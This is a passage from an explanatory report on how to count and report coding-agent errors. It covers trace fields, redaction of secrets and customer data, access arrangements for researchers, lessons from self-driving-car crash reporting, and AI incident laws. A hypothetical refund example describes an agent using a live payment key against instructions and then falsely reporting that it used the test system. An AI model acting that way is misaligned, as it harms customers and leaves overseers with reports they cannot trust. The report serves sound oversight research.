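4. **Authority:** the instruction or rule that allowed the action, who or what approved it, and whether the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that it was authorised.
5. **Outcome:** whether anyone reversed the action or lost something, according to the owner a month later.

The session identifier matters most, because it lets a company find the other facts in records that other systems already keep. Part of the mechanism exists, since Claude Code gives every shell command the identifier of the current trace when tracing is on. A database client could attach that identifier to each query, and the database could store it in its log. The database would then start a record whenever an agent's query deleted something, even if the agent had only run a test suite without detecting that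 the tests were connected to live data.

The list leaves out what each credential could reach. This matters for judging potential harm and estimating how often sessions contain a hazard, but a daily snapshot of the keys and permissions on each machine would probably supply it with much less effort. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* recommends recording when a dangerous combination of settings was first observed and last verified. The two commands show only when the developers' agents deleted production tables, while these records would show how long the agents could have done so.

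Suppose a company keeps these fields for 20,000 sessions. If outside changes are about as common as irreversible actions were in Anthropic's API sample, the sessions will include about 6,400 of them. Reviewers find that the evidence supports 6,300, contradicts 10 and is inconclusive for 90. The owners of the affected systems settle 80 of the inconclusive cases and say that 4 of those 80 were unauthorised. The other 10 remain unresolved.

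The company can then report between 14 and 24 unauthorised changes, or 7 to 12 per 10,000 sessions. Allowing for chance widens the range to about 4 to 18 per 10,000. Reporting a range shows that some cases are unresolved, whereas a single figure would hide a decision to count them all as harmless or all as errors.

This rate would not include misreports, because identifying them also requires the agent's closing message. Claude Code deletes local session transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that fills in the outcome field by asking owners about losses a month later needs to have saved its own copy of the trace.

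## Can traces be studied without exposing credentials, code and customer data?

A trace that shows whose data an agent deleted will often contain some of that data, along with passwords and private code. Companies therefore have good reasons to keep their traces from outsiders, and researchers usually remove parts of traces before publishing them. These precautions protect people but can also hide errors.

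### How sensitive material enters a trace

Whatever a tool returns normally ends up in the trace. In the collection that Baumann and colleagues describe, reading files accounted for 14.7% of the tool calls and shell commands for more than 45%. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a shop's refunds are failing. Each step could add something sensitive:

- The agent opens the environment file, where many projects keep their passwords and keys, to see which payment service the shop uses.
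- It runs the refund program, whose debug output includes a login token.
- It looks up ten failed refunds in the database and gets ten customers' names, addresses and orders.
- It reads the private code that decides who qualifies for a refund.
- If it is a computer-use agent, it takes a screenshot of the payment dashboard, with an unrelated customer's complaint open in another window.

Credentials often leak through debug output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. It found 1,371 credential problems in 437 skills, and 73.5% of them involved console logs, debug output or similar messages. A developer might see such a message, but an agent's software also sends it to the model.

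### Secrets in published data

No study seems to have counted the secrets in a published collection of coding-agent sessions. The closest measurements cover general AI training datasets and the files that agents leave behind in projects.

IT Brief UK reports that a scan of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, found 428 containing a Claude Code settings file that lists the shell commands a user has approved. Users sometimes approve commands with a password or key typed into them, and 33 of the 428 files contained credentials, including production tokens and test logins. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), ordinary secret scanners often miss these credentials because they look in source code and version histories.

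*Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026), a blog post by the security consultant ironPeak, found working credentials in roughly 2.4% of public repositories that contained an AI tool's settings folder, but it doesn't give the sample size. This percentage isn't a rate per session, because one file can accumulate content over many sessions.

Published chat logs can spread credentials. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports a scan of the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. His company, Truffle Security, which makes the scanning tool TruffleHog, found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets, under 1% of those it scanned. One was a key that someone had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation. WildChat, a public collection of chats, included that conversation, and the key had since spread to 1,131 datasets.

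Deleting the key from WildChat would leave the other copies in place, so Ayrey advises owners to replace any key that has ever been public. Developers could do the same before publishing agent logs, since a cancelled key is harmless. But customers can't replace an address or medical history that appears in a log.

SWE-chat's cleaning procedure follows WildChat's. Baumann and colleagues searched every prompt and response for names, email addresses and phone numbers, and removed credentials with TruffleHog. They don't mention tool output, where file contents and database rows appear. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) built a later dataset from SWE-chat and redacted it further, replacing email addresses and removing session logs that developers had committed to their projects.

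Private traces probably contain more secrets than public ones. GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written directly into the code.

### The production key and the test key

Removing secrets from a trace can also remove the evidence of an error. In the refund example, suppose the developer told the agent to use only the test account. The agent opens the settings for both the test system and the live one, sends a refund and reports success. The table shows three versions of this trace.

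| Step | Original trace | Secrets deleted | Typed placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the test settings | Key ending 81c | Key REMOVED | TEST_PAYMENT_KEY_1 |
| Opens the live settings | Key ending 5d0 | Key REMOVED | LIVE_PAYMENT_KEY_1 |
| Sends a £40 refund | Key ending 5d0, to Ana Ruiz | Key REMOVED, to REMOVED | LIVE_PAYMENT_KEY_1, to CUSTOMER_1 |
| Closing message | "I sent a refund on the test system and it worked" | Same | Same |

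If the secrets are deleted from the trace, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent followed the instruction or paid out real money. Placeholders hide the key and the customer's name but still show that the agent used the live key, which means the refund was unauthorised and the closing message misreported what happened.

The placeholders work because each value keeps the same label throughout and the label describes the value. Here the consistent labels would be enough, since a reviewer could match the key used for the refund to the one in the live settings. But if the key was loaded before the session began, the description in its label may be the only clue that it is a live key.

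Redaction software has to identify a key's type before removing the key. Some payment companies put "test" or "live" in the key itself, but for other keys, someone has to supply a list of their types, which may be wrong. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, thought his Railway key was for managing web addresses. A placeholder based on his description would have contained the same mistake, so placeholders should also include which system accepted the key.

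Within one session, the software can number values as they appear. To compare sessions, it needs a keyed mapping:

placeholder = type + F(secret, value)

The function F always turns the same value into the same code, and only someone with the secret can check which value a code stands for. If F used no secret, anyone could run it on all one billion possible UK mobile numbers and see which one matched a customer's code. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a paper on exporting agent traces, cites Crypto-PAn, which encodes internet addresses this way using a secret.

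*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed people's coding sessions with different agents. The study's software replaced keys, email addresses and user names with placeholders on each participant's computer, and showed the participant every replacement before uploading anything. It then repeated the replacement on the researchers' server. Participants could check what would leave their machines, though they may not have recognised every secret in a long log.

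### Mistakes in redaction

Redacting too much can damage a measurement as much as redacting too little. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched another registry of skills for code that prints credentials. Of 433 suspected cases, only 22 printed a real secret. The search couldn't distinguish secrets from server addresses, file paths or the names of keys. A redaction tool with the same weakness would delete the details that show which system an agent changed.

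Searching for known secrets avoids most of these false alarms. *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026) is a tool that checks Claude Code transcripts for keys the user supplies, including copies with extra backslashes added during logging. It can't find a key the user forgot to supply.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes keeping keys out of the model's context and having a separate vault handle them when a call runs. The trace could then record only the key's name, so nobody would have to remove the key later. This wouldn't protect customer records or private code, which the agent often has to read.

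A company can measure how many errors redaction hides by having one group of reviewers label the original traces and another label redacted copies. If the first group found 50 errors and the second found 40 of them, redaction would have hidden a fifth of the errors that reviewers can otherwise find. Researchers with access only to redacted traces could then raise their error estimates by a quarter, assuming that redaction caused no extra false alarms.

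### What placeholders still reveal

Placeholders hide values, but the surrounding text can still identify people. A note such as "refund for the mayor's order" identifies the customer even if the name has been replaced with CUSTOMER_1. If the same customer code appears in forty sessions, staff may recognise someone who complains often. In a public project, one distinctive line of code may be enough to find the repository and its developers. The types of placeholder are also useful to attackers, because they show which projects let agents reach live systems.

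A company may also want to hide how it works. *RedAct* (2026) describes a method that generalises the parts of a trace a competitor could reuse, such as formulas, thresholds and choices of tool, while keeping evidence for an audit. But auditors sometimes need the exact threshold. If an agent raised the limit for automatic refunds from £50 to £5,000, a trace that recorded only a change to the limit would not show how serious the error was.

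Redacted traces need to be tested for both privacy and usefulness. *Where the Evidence Lives* examines whether a reader of an exported trace can identify the customer a request concerned, and whether the trace still helps diagnose what happened. A company could run both tests on its own redacted traces before sharing any.

### Five ways to give researchers access

The arrangements below differ in how much outsiders can check.

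| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | What they can verify |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer publishes totals | Figures for groups above a minimum size | Whether the figures are consistent |
| Users publish their logs | Redacted sessions | Most labels, by rereading the sessions |
| Researchers publish labels without the text | Labels, session details and code | The calculations, and labels for any sessions they can get elsewhere |
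| Customers analyse their own traces | Counts | The program, but not the data |
| Vetted researchers read traces in a secure environment | The researchers' findings | Little directly, but a second approved team could repeat the work |

Totals published by an agent's developer cover the most use while exposing the least private data. But outsiders have to trust the developer's labels, and minimum group sizes can hide rare errors. For example, if a developer reports only types of error that affected at least ten customers, and twelve customers each lost data in a different way, the tables would omit all twelve losses. The developer could keep the total correct by combining the small groups into one row.

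Studies of public logs are the easiest to check. Several teams have studied SWE-chat, for example, and can dispute each other's labels because they can read the same sessions. But publication can't be undone, so all sensitive data has to be removed before release.

Tang and colleagues released their labels, details of every session and code that reproduces their results, but not the chats. They quoted only from projects whose licences permit reuse. A reader can therefore confirm that 11 episodes have the most severe label, but may not be able to judge whether each one deserves it. The researchers also released the program that collected the SpecStory sessions, so others can collect them again if the developers haven't taken them down. If a company released labels for private sessions, outsiders couldn't check them this way.

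Customers could keep their traces and export only counts. Forty companies, for example, could run the same detector and report how many sessions they had, how many it flagged, and how many errors staff found in a random sample. The random sample is essential because flags alone aren't enough to calculate an error rate. Outsiders could inspect the detector and send each company test traces with planted errors to see whether its copy found them, but they couldn't tell whether a company had left out its worst team. Small counts can also expose people, since one deleted database in a team of two narrows the suspects to two developers.

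Vetted researchers could see the most detail. National statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse sensitive records on controlled systems, and the offices check the results before release. Under a similar arrangement, researchers could read the original trace, see which key the agent used and ask the system's owner about the loss. Their findings would be more credible if they drew the sample themselves and the company couldn't choose the researchers or veto publication.

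The company would also have to keep the traces long enough for a second team to check them, which conflicts with the usual advice to delete sensitive data promptly. Once the replays were ready, Kim and colleagues deleted each participant's session and the replay materials they had built from it. This protected the participants, but nobody can now compare the replays with the original sessions.

### Legal and contractual limits

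Trade secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that sends a trace to researchers without a confidentiality agreement could therefore weaken the trade secret protection of any code in the trace.

Customers whose records appear in a trace are usually not the agent's users, so a developer who agrees to share a session can't consent for them. Replacing their details with consistent placeholders doesn't fully solve this problem. Under EU data protection law, the records generally still count as personal data for a company that can link them back to people, although the law makes some allowances for research.

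Enterprise contracts may also forbid storing traces. *SOK* (2025), a review of security risks in AI-assisted programming, describes a privacy mode in Cursor under which neither Cursor nor any third party stored the customer's code. If someone discovers a loss a month later, a vendor with such terms cannot review the session. The contract might allow a detector to run during the session and save only a count of suspected errors, but nobody could later check whether the detector was right.

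### The deployments that are missing

These limits tend to exclude commercial work. SWE-chat contains only public repositories whose licences allow redistribution, so it has no proprietary code. Of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' study, eight used coding agents mostly for personal projects and only three mostly for work. In an interview reported in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an engineer said that senior leaders had at first discouraged outside AI tools because they feared leaks. A company with that concern is unlikely to publish its logs once it adopts an agent. Banks and hospitals have similar reasons for caution, and their agents may work in systems that hold the most valuable data.

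An invented example shows how much a study could miss:

| | Sessions that researchers can study | Sessions they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sessions | 60% | 40% |
| Severe errors per 10,000 sessions | 3 | 12 |
| Average loss per error | £500 | £50,000 |

A study of the available sessions would report 3 errors per 10,000, while the rate for all sessions is 6.6. The available sessions make up 60% of all sessions but account for less than 1% of the losses. That share would rise to only about 1.5% if the missing sessions had the same error rate as the available ones.

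Researchers can at least show how much the missing sessions might matter. Baumann and colleagues did this for sessions that users abandoned, which their collection doesn't capture. The average success score in their data was 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would fall to 51.2.

The same calculation works for errors. Suppose researchers find 5 severe errors per 10,000 sessions but can't see 10% of all sessions. If the error rate in the unseen sessions were ten times as high, the overall rate would be 9.5 per 10,000. If they couldn't see 40%, the overall rate would be 23 per 10,000. Agent developers could narrow this range by publishing the share of sessions that their privacy terms prevent researchers from studying, which would reveal nothing about any particular customer.

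## What can crash and disengagement reports for self-driving cars teach?

Companies that test self-driving cars also hold private records of their cars' mistakes, but regulators make them hand over some of those records. California has required reports on takeovers by human drivers since 2014, and the US government has required crash reports since 2021. Regulators have since rewritten both sets of rules, and their reasons are useful to anyone trying to count agents' errors.

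### California's disengagement reports

Under California's old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement meant that the car stopped driving itself because its technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Each year, companies told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) where and why each disengagement happened and who initiated it. They also reported how many miles each car drove itself on public roads each month, so anyone could calculate the number of disengagements per 1,000 miles.

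Those rates could change sharply from year to year. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* says Apple had about 872 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018 and about 8.5 per 1,000 in 2019 (64 in 7,544 miles). Apple's cars may have improved, but a hundredfold improvement in a year when they drove a tenth as far is hard to believe. A change in what Apple counted or where it tested could explain much of the drop.

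The rule left companies a lot of room to decide which takeovers counted as disengagements. Suppose two firms test identical cars, and each firm's drivers take over 200 times in 100,000 miles. One firm reports all 200. The other replays each takeover in a simulator, concludes that the car would have coped in 180 of them, and reports only 20, so its cars look ten times as reliable. This probably happened to some extent, since California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed that companies report disengagements even if a simulation later showed them to be unnecessary.

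According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the regulation covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the regulator could read its own rule that broadly, companies may have read it differently from one another.

Even if every firm had counted disengagements the same way, one that tested on quiet suburban streets would have had fewer per mile than one that tested in central San Francisco. Cautious test drivers would also have made a car look worse by taking over more often.

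The reports also left out much of the driving. They covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026), but not commercial services run under deployment permits. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

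In April 2026, the DMV abolished disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, companies instead report four things every month:

- **System failures:** each time a test driver took over because a malfunction had stopped the system from driving reliably, whatever a simulation later predicts.
- **Immobilisations:** each time a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and a person had to drive or retrieve it.
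- **Hard braking:** each time a car under test slowed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
- **Miles:** the distance that the cars drove themselves.

These reporting duties begin 120 days after the regulations take effect, so there is little evidence yet on how well they work. Deciding what counts as a system failure still requires some judgement, but hard braking depends only on the car's own measurements. The DMV also extended most of the new reporting to commercial services, but it requires hard-braking reports only for testing.

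### The federal crash-reporting order

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. Until then, it had few sources of prompt crash reports, and they were inconsistent between manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and the more common Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises.

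A company must report a crash, regardless of who was at fault, if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash met at least one of several criteria. According to NHTSA, these include a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, and property damage above a threshold.

The 30-second window brings in crashes that happen just after the driving system shuts down. In 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its system shutting down. The company could have left that crash out if the order had covered only crashes with the system on.

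NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Originally, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day and update the report after ten days. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, gives them five days to report serious crashes and requires monthly reports of minor ones. Companies no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, and when several companies know about the same crash, usually only one has to report it.

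The amendment also removed some minor crashes from the data. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another vehicle hitting a driverless car and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no other serious consequence. Companies stopped having to report such crashes in June 2025, so a fall in reported crashes at that point would not show that the cars had become safer.

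Companies may not be reporting all crashes to NHTSA. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the new version of the program for failing to address under-reporting.

The federal order also doesn't collect mileage data. The State Assembly's paper counts 927 crashes reported in the 12 months to June 2026, but we can't tell from that count alone whether driverless cars crash often. California's monthly mileage reports should provide the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for that state.

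### The mileage needed to prove safety

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare to measure quickly. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as people. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars had no fatal crashes at all, the required distance would be

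−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three described earlier also applies to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive the required 275 million miles. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. California's test fleets drove 9 million miles in a year, so they would need about 30 years to drive even 275 million miles, and the software would have changed many times by then.

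Comparing a fleet with human drivers takes far fewer miles for more common events. Kalra and Paddock put human drivers at 77 injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate was no worse, and only 1.6 million without a crash to show the same for its crash rate. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths, since a car that avoids scraping bumpers could still sometimes fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

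### Comparing the cars with people

Most companies report every crash that meets the reporting triggers, while many human drivers settle minor collisions between themselves. Comparing company reports with police records would therefore make self-driving cars look worse than they are.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Waymo, corrected for this in a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They took Waymo's crashes from the NHTSA data and its mileage from the company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. They compared the resulting crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles that led to a reported injury. They also had significantly fewer crashes overall with airbag deployments or suspected serious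 injuries.

NHTSA estimates that police never record about 32% of crashes with injuries, so the corrected human rate is

corrected rate = police-recorded rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

Correcting for the estimated 32% of injury crashes missing from police records raises the human rate by 47%. The correction matters little when the difference is large, and without it the 96% reduction would still be about 94%. But it can reverse the result when the two rates are close. If police record 2 injury crashes per million miles for people and a company reports 2.5 for its cars, the cars' rate is 25% higher than the recorded human rate but about 15% lower than the corrected rate of 2.9. The 32% is a national estimate, so if drivers in these cities report more of their crashes, the correction is too large and makes the cars look better than they should.

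Waymo had an interest in the result, and although outsiders can check its crashes in the federal data, its mileage is harder to check. The study covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, so it can't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

No human baseline seems to exist for coding agents. Developers deleted live databases before coding agents existed, but most companies had no reason to publish how often it happened. A firm that found 5 severe errors per 10,000 agent sessions couldn't tell whether its staff would have made fewer.

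A hosting provider could build part of a baseline without relying on anyone to report errors. It could record whether a person or an agent made each deletion, then compare how often owners cancelled each group's deletions. It would have to separate test systems from live ones, because agents may delete far more temporary databases than people do.

### Rules for agents modelled on rules for cars

The crash order's most useful feature is that its triggers are facts other people can check. A company can report that an airbag deployed without judging whether the car drove badly. A rule requiring companies to report "serious agent errors" would have the same problem as disengagement reports, because each company would define "serious" for itself. The table lists some possible triggers for agents that are more concrete.

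| Rule for cars | Possible rule for agents | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is towed or an airbag deploys | Somebody restores live data from a backup after an agent changed it | The company that owns the data |
| Someone goes to hospital | An agent causes a loss to someone other than its user | The person affected, or the site owner |
| The system was on within 30 seconds of the crash | An agent, or a scheduled job it created, changed the system in the previous 24 hours | The owner of the system |
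| The car brakes hard | An automatic check stops a deletion on a live system | The agent's software |
| Monthly miles | Monthly sessions, tool calls and irreversible actions | The agent's software |

A rule like the one in the third row would cover some agents that weren't at fault, just as the crash order covers cars that somebody else hit. Investigators could remove those cases later, but they couldn't add cases that companies never reported.

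Every company also needs to count exposure in the same way. A mile is the same length for every car manufacturer, but agent vendors can divide the same work into different numbers of sessions. A reporting rule would therefore have to define a session as well as require companies to count sessions.

Sorting events by severity keeps the paperwork manageable. NHTSA requires a report of a death within days but allows a month for minor damage such as a dented door. A similar rule for agents might require a separate report for each unrecoverable loss and a monthly total of recoverable ones. If the regulator later changed its definition of an unrecoverable loss, it would have to publish counts under both definitions for a while so that readers didn't mistake the change for a trend.

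Most of the data comes from minor events. According to the State Assembly's paper, companies have reported more than 2,000 crashes of automated cars to NHTSA since 2021, but only 218 with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Seven serious injuries over five years and several firms are too few to learn much about any one company's cars.

Minor events are useful only if they are related to serious ones, though. Disengagements were frequent and were reported with mileage, but after more than ten years the DMV still found them uninformative. Interruptions of coding agents have similar faults, as discussed earlier. Regulators could also distort behaviour by counting minor events. A company that wanted fewer hard-braking reports might make its cars brake too gently, and an agent vendor that had to publish its blocked deletions might loosen the check that blocks them.

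Reports of zero are also worth keeping. California requires companies with testing permits to report even when they have nothing to count. In one past year, 33 of them told the DMV that they hadn't tested on public roads, according to CollisionWeek. This let the DMV distinguish them from a company that hadn't filed, whose permit it suspended. NHTSA gave up this check when it ended reports for months without crashes.

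Finally, a regulator needs access to the underlying record as well as the company's account of it. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Manufacturers must now certify that their test cars store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and must keep that data for three years. Regulators could likewise check a company's account of an agent's error against the agent's trace, but only if the company keeps the trace.

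### Where the comparison fails

Coding and computer-use agents have no equivalent of a car's odometer. Miles aren't all equally dangerous, but every car records them, and a buyer or inspector can read them. Sessions and tool calls are counted only in software that the vendor or its customer controls. A regulator could audit that software, but would have to do so for every product, including open-source agents that anyone can modify.

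Crashes are also harder to miss than agents' errors. A crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and often another driver with a reason to complain, whereas the site's owner in the Medicare case noticed nothing. Failures of self-driving cars can go unnoticed too, though the problem is milder. The DMV knew about stuck driverless cars only from the news and social media, and San Francisco officials thought the reports they received were a fraction of the total, partly because many cars got stuck late at night when few people were around. California therefore made companies report immobilisations themselves.

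The scale is also very different. Only 36 companies hold a California permit to test with a driver, and six hold one to test without a driver. If coding agents ran a million sessions a day (an invented figure) and caused severe damage in 5 of every 10,000, the rough estimate from public logs, they would cause about 180,000 severe errors a year. That is nearly 200 times the number of crashes that companies reported to NHTSA in a year. An agency could not investigate each error, so it would probably have to collect totals and investigate a random sample.

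The hardest difference to overcome between self-driving cars and agents is that customers often operate the agents. California requires companies to test cars with their own staff or contractors, and Waymo runs its own taxis, so one company has the car and its logs, and learns of any crash. When an agent causes a loss, its developer may have the logs but not know about the loss, and the customer knows about the loss but may not know which agent caused it.

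Level 2 driver assistance is a closer comparison to agents, because private owners drive those cars and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. The reporting deadline in NHTSA's order starts when the company receives notice of a crash. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it data after a crash will learn of more crashes, and report more, than one that relies on customers' complaints. Under the same rule, the agent vendor with the best monitoring would look the most dangerous. Requiring both the vendor and the customer to report could reduce the problem, but someone would have to match their reports. NHTSA already has this difficulty, and warns that some of its chart totals exceed the number of crashes because several companies reported the same crash with different details.

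### Would a company have to report a deleted database?

Several laws already require reports of AI incidents, but their triggers are very different from those in the crash order. If a coding agent deleted a small company's customer database, the company could lose a week's work without anyone being hurt.

| Law | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
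| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Usually no, as an ordinary coding agent isn't a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Possibly, if the loss is serious harm to property |
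| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force) | Developers of the largest models | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | No |

Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The federal crash order sets its property damage threshold at $1,000. Lawmakers designed SB 53 to warn the state about disasters, so a high threshold makes sense. But the reports will provide almost no information about ordinary errors, and a year with no reports could still include thousands of deleted databases.

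The EU's rules come closest to requiring similar reports for AI agents. Whether they cover an agent's error depends largely on whether lost data counts as property and how large a loss must be to count as serious. The model's provider would also have to learn about the loss and connect it to its model, which is unlikely if the customer used another company's agent built on that model and complained only to their hosting company. None of these laws requires providers to report how much people used their systems, so even a complete set of incident reports would not show how often incidents happen relative to use.

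The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation is more likely to apply. Under it, the accidental destruction of personal data can be a reportable breach even if no outsider saw the data. The company that lost the database would have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, so quickly restoring the data from a backup might remove the duty. The notice must include details such as the approximate number of people affected and the likely consequences, but it doesn't have to identify the software that deleted the data.
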